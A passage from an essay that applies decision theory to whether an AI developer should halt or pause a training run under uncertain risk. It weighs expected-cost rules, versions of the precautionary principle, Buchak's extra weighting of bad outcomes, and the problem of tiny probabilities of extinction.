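Levi's remedy was to add a second step, in which the decision-maker uses another rule to choose among the E-admissible options. Stewart suggests that precaution could be applied in this step, after people have weighed the costs and benefits. With only two options, using the worst-case rule in the second step leads to nearly the same decisions as using it alone. With more options, the first step can eliminate a half measure that doesn't have the lowest expected cost under any plausible probability, even if its expected cost is never very high.

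Pausing to learn more is often better than either halting or continuing. The earlier example assumed a $200 million pause that would show for certain whether the model would cross, though few real pauses would be so conclusive. If halting costs $2 billion and R is 50, continuing has an expected cost of $100 million when p is 0.1% and $3 billion when p is 3%. The expected cost of pausing is $202 million and $260 million respectively, including the chance of having to abandon the run afterwards. People who can't agree on which p is right could still agree to pause, because at worst its expected cost is about $100 million more than that of the best alternative.

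### The precautionary principle and the risks of halting

Many people would appeal to the precautionary principle instead of calculating any of this. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, written in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, goes further by calling for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

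Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks. Halting an AI run may delay medical research or let a more careless company take the lead. A rule proposed by the philosopher Martin Peterson removes any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some minimum. If continuing might lead to a catastrophe and halting might let a rival cause the same one, the rule removes both and leaves the developer with no options.

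Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than forgone gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect both probabilities and the side effects of regulation. After a widely reported AI break-in, for example, people may picture the next one much more vividly than they picture the patients who would have benefited from a delayed model. These biases explain how someone could misjudge a halt, but they don't show that any particular halt was a mistake.

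The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) tries to rescue the principle by using maximin only when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and face unacceptable outcomes otherwise. His fuller 2006 version adds that the threats must be realistic. He argues that climate change meets these conditions, partly because stabilising emissions would cost only about 2% of world production. A six-week halt might also meet them, if $2 billion seems trivial beside the possible harm. A permanent halt probably wouldn't, since many people care a lot about what advanced AI could do for them. A halt that leaves a rival free to cause the same disaster wouldn't meet them either, because maximin is attractive only if the safe option is really safe.

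Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that these conditions identify the easy cases. Almost any decision rule recommends a precaution that sacrifices little and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so Gardiner's version doesn't help when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or might not work. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that one rule captures what people mean by precaution, and describes a handful of practices from navigation as closer to that meaning.

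Steel's own version of the precautionary principle has three parts. First, uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. Second, each application must specify how serious the harm is, how much evidence is enough, and what precaution to take. Third, the precaution must be proportionate, meaning consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the same standard of harm and evidence doesn't also count against it, and efficient if no other consistent precaution costs less.

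Suppose a developer adopts the standard "if some scientific evidence suggests that an action could lead to a catastrophe, do not take it". If some evidence suggests that the training run could lead to a catastrophe, and equally good evidence suggests that halting it could lead to one by helping a reckless rival, the standard rules out both actions, so the developer can't use it to justify a halt. The developer could require stronger evidence, if only one of the two risks would then meet the standard, or look for a different precaution, such as a halt that also binds the rival. Efficiency would then favor a six-week pause over abandoning the run if both met the safety target. Steel adds that ignoring very improbable harms doesn't solve the problem of consistency, because the precaution's harms may also be probable enough to count.

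A stop rule based on expected cost addresses Sunstein's objection by including the risks of halting. Suppose R is 99 and halting creates a 1% chance of the same $198 billion harm that a missed threshold would cause. The expected cost of halting then rises from about $2 billion to about $4 billion, and the break-even probability rises from 1% to 2%. The developer has to estimate one more uncertain number but can still decide whether to halt.

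Stewart extends earlier results by Peterson to prove that a developer can't both follow an absolute rule against taking the more dangerous option and weigh costs against benefits. If it must reject any option that is clearly more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe, it can't accept even one case in which better odds of a good outcome justify the extra danger. The proof is short because accepting one such case almost amounts to denying the rule. It still holds when people can't compare all the probabilities or values, although the rule's defenders had hoped to avoid the conflict in those cases.

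### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Buchak (2019) argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that people may reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, as long as good outcomes still count. This approach falls between worst-case rules and ordinary expected cost. In one of her illustrations, a cautious person squares the probability of doing better than the worst case. If the chance of avoiding disaster is 99%, that person gives it a weight of 0.99², or about 98%, which leaves about 2% for the disaster instead of 1%.

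In the running example, this lowers the flip ratio from 160 to about 81 under normal errors and from 29 to about 15 under heavy-tailed errors. Squaring the probability therefore has about the same effect as doubling R. Under normal errors, a developer with an R of 100 would have continued before but should now halt. A developer with an R of 10 may still continue under either type of error.

Buchak also argues, on ethical grounds, that someone choosing for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This gives a developer reason to be more careful with the public's safety than with its own money. But the argument doesn't establish how cautious a reasonable person can be, and Buchak sees little hope that people will converge on a single attitude.

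The argument for extra weight is separate from the argument for using the top of a range. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which is pessimism about imprecisely known probabilities, from risk avoidance, which applies even when the probabilities are known. A developer could have both attitudes but should state them separately, so that nobody counts the same caution twice by raising R.

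### When tiny probabilities decide everything

The problem with counting every possible harm is that one speculative figure could force developers to halt almost every large run. Suppose someone believes that one crossing in a million would lead to human extinction, and counts the loss as 10 quadrillion future lives at $10 million each. The expected harm of a crossing is then $100 quadrillion and R is 50 million, so the developer should halt unless the chance of crossing is below 1 in 50 million. In the running example, the margin would be about 44 points with normal errors and about 2,700 points with heavy-tailed ones. Anyone could double R by assuming twice as many future lives.

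Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a minute chance of a large enough gain or loss can outweigh everything else. A single improbable outcome is enough, whereas Weitzman's theorem requires a heavy tail. A fanatical rule doesn't reliably favor caution, because someone could claim a one-in-a-million chance that halting lets a hostile state build the AI that causes extinction. The decision would then depend on the difference between the probability of extinction if training halts and the probability if it continues, and nobody can measure either.

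One answer is to ignore any probability below a cut-off. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat has to be a realistic possibility. They don't agree on what makes it realistic, and a numerical cut-off can lead developers to ignore risks that add up over many runs or over the intervals of a single run. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, developers would ignore an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster in each of 2,000 runs, although the combined risk is 9.5%. Applying the cut-off to a whole policy instead of a single run reduces this problem, but people can still disagree about where one policy ends and another begins.

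The developer could require a plausible mechanism for a threat instead of a minimum probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this approach to David Resnik, who wants scientific reasons for taking a threat seriously but accepts that a plausible threat may be extremely unlikely. This requirement would exclude arbitrary claims but not a detailed, well-argued story about extinction, so a tiny probability could still determine whether to halt training.

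Capping the harm has a larger effect. If the cap is the value of everyone alive today, about $80 quadrillion, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction contributes $80 billion to the expected harm, and R falls from 50,000,000 to 40. But harm beyond the cap is ignored, so the loss of all future generations adds nothing to the deaths of everyone now living, which many people would find unacceptable. A higher cap would include some of those generations, but R would rise in proportion.

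It is also reasonable to be more sceptical of claims of greater harm. If the probability assigned to a claim falls at least tenfold whenever the claimed harm grows tenfold, larger claims do not increase expected harm. This discount is sensible when someone has made up the numbers, but it assumes that greater harms really are that much less likely. That assumption may be false for a danger such as extinction, whose probability cannot be estimated from past events.

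The remaining option is to accept the conclusion and halt. Some people think extinction is bad enough to justify this, and the arithmetic supports halting if they are right about the probability and the value of the future. But they would have to apply the same reasoning to every other decision with a remote connection to extinction, including the decision to halt. Buchak's approach does not avoid this problem, because giving extra weight to bad outcomes makes a tiny chance of disaster count for even more.

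Many real disputes can avoid the problem. In the running example, the chances of crossing are 0.62% and 3.3%, which are small but not tiny, and the tiny probability enters the calculation only through R. The developer can therefore calculate R with and without the outcomes it considers speculative. Suppose R is 50 when it includes only a 1% chance of a pandemic, and 50 million when it also includes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. With heavy-tailed errors the flip ratio is 29, so the developer should halt on either figure, without settling what future generations are worth. With normal errors the flip ratio is 160, so the case for halting would depend entirely on the extinction estimate, and a developer that halts for that reason should say so.
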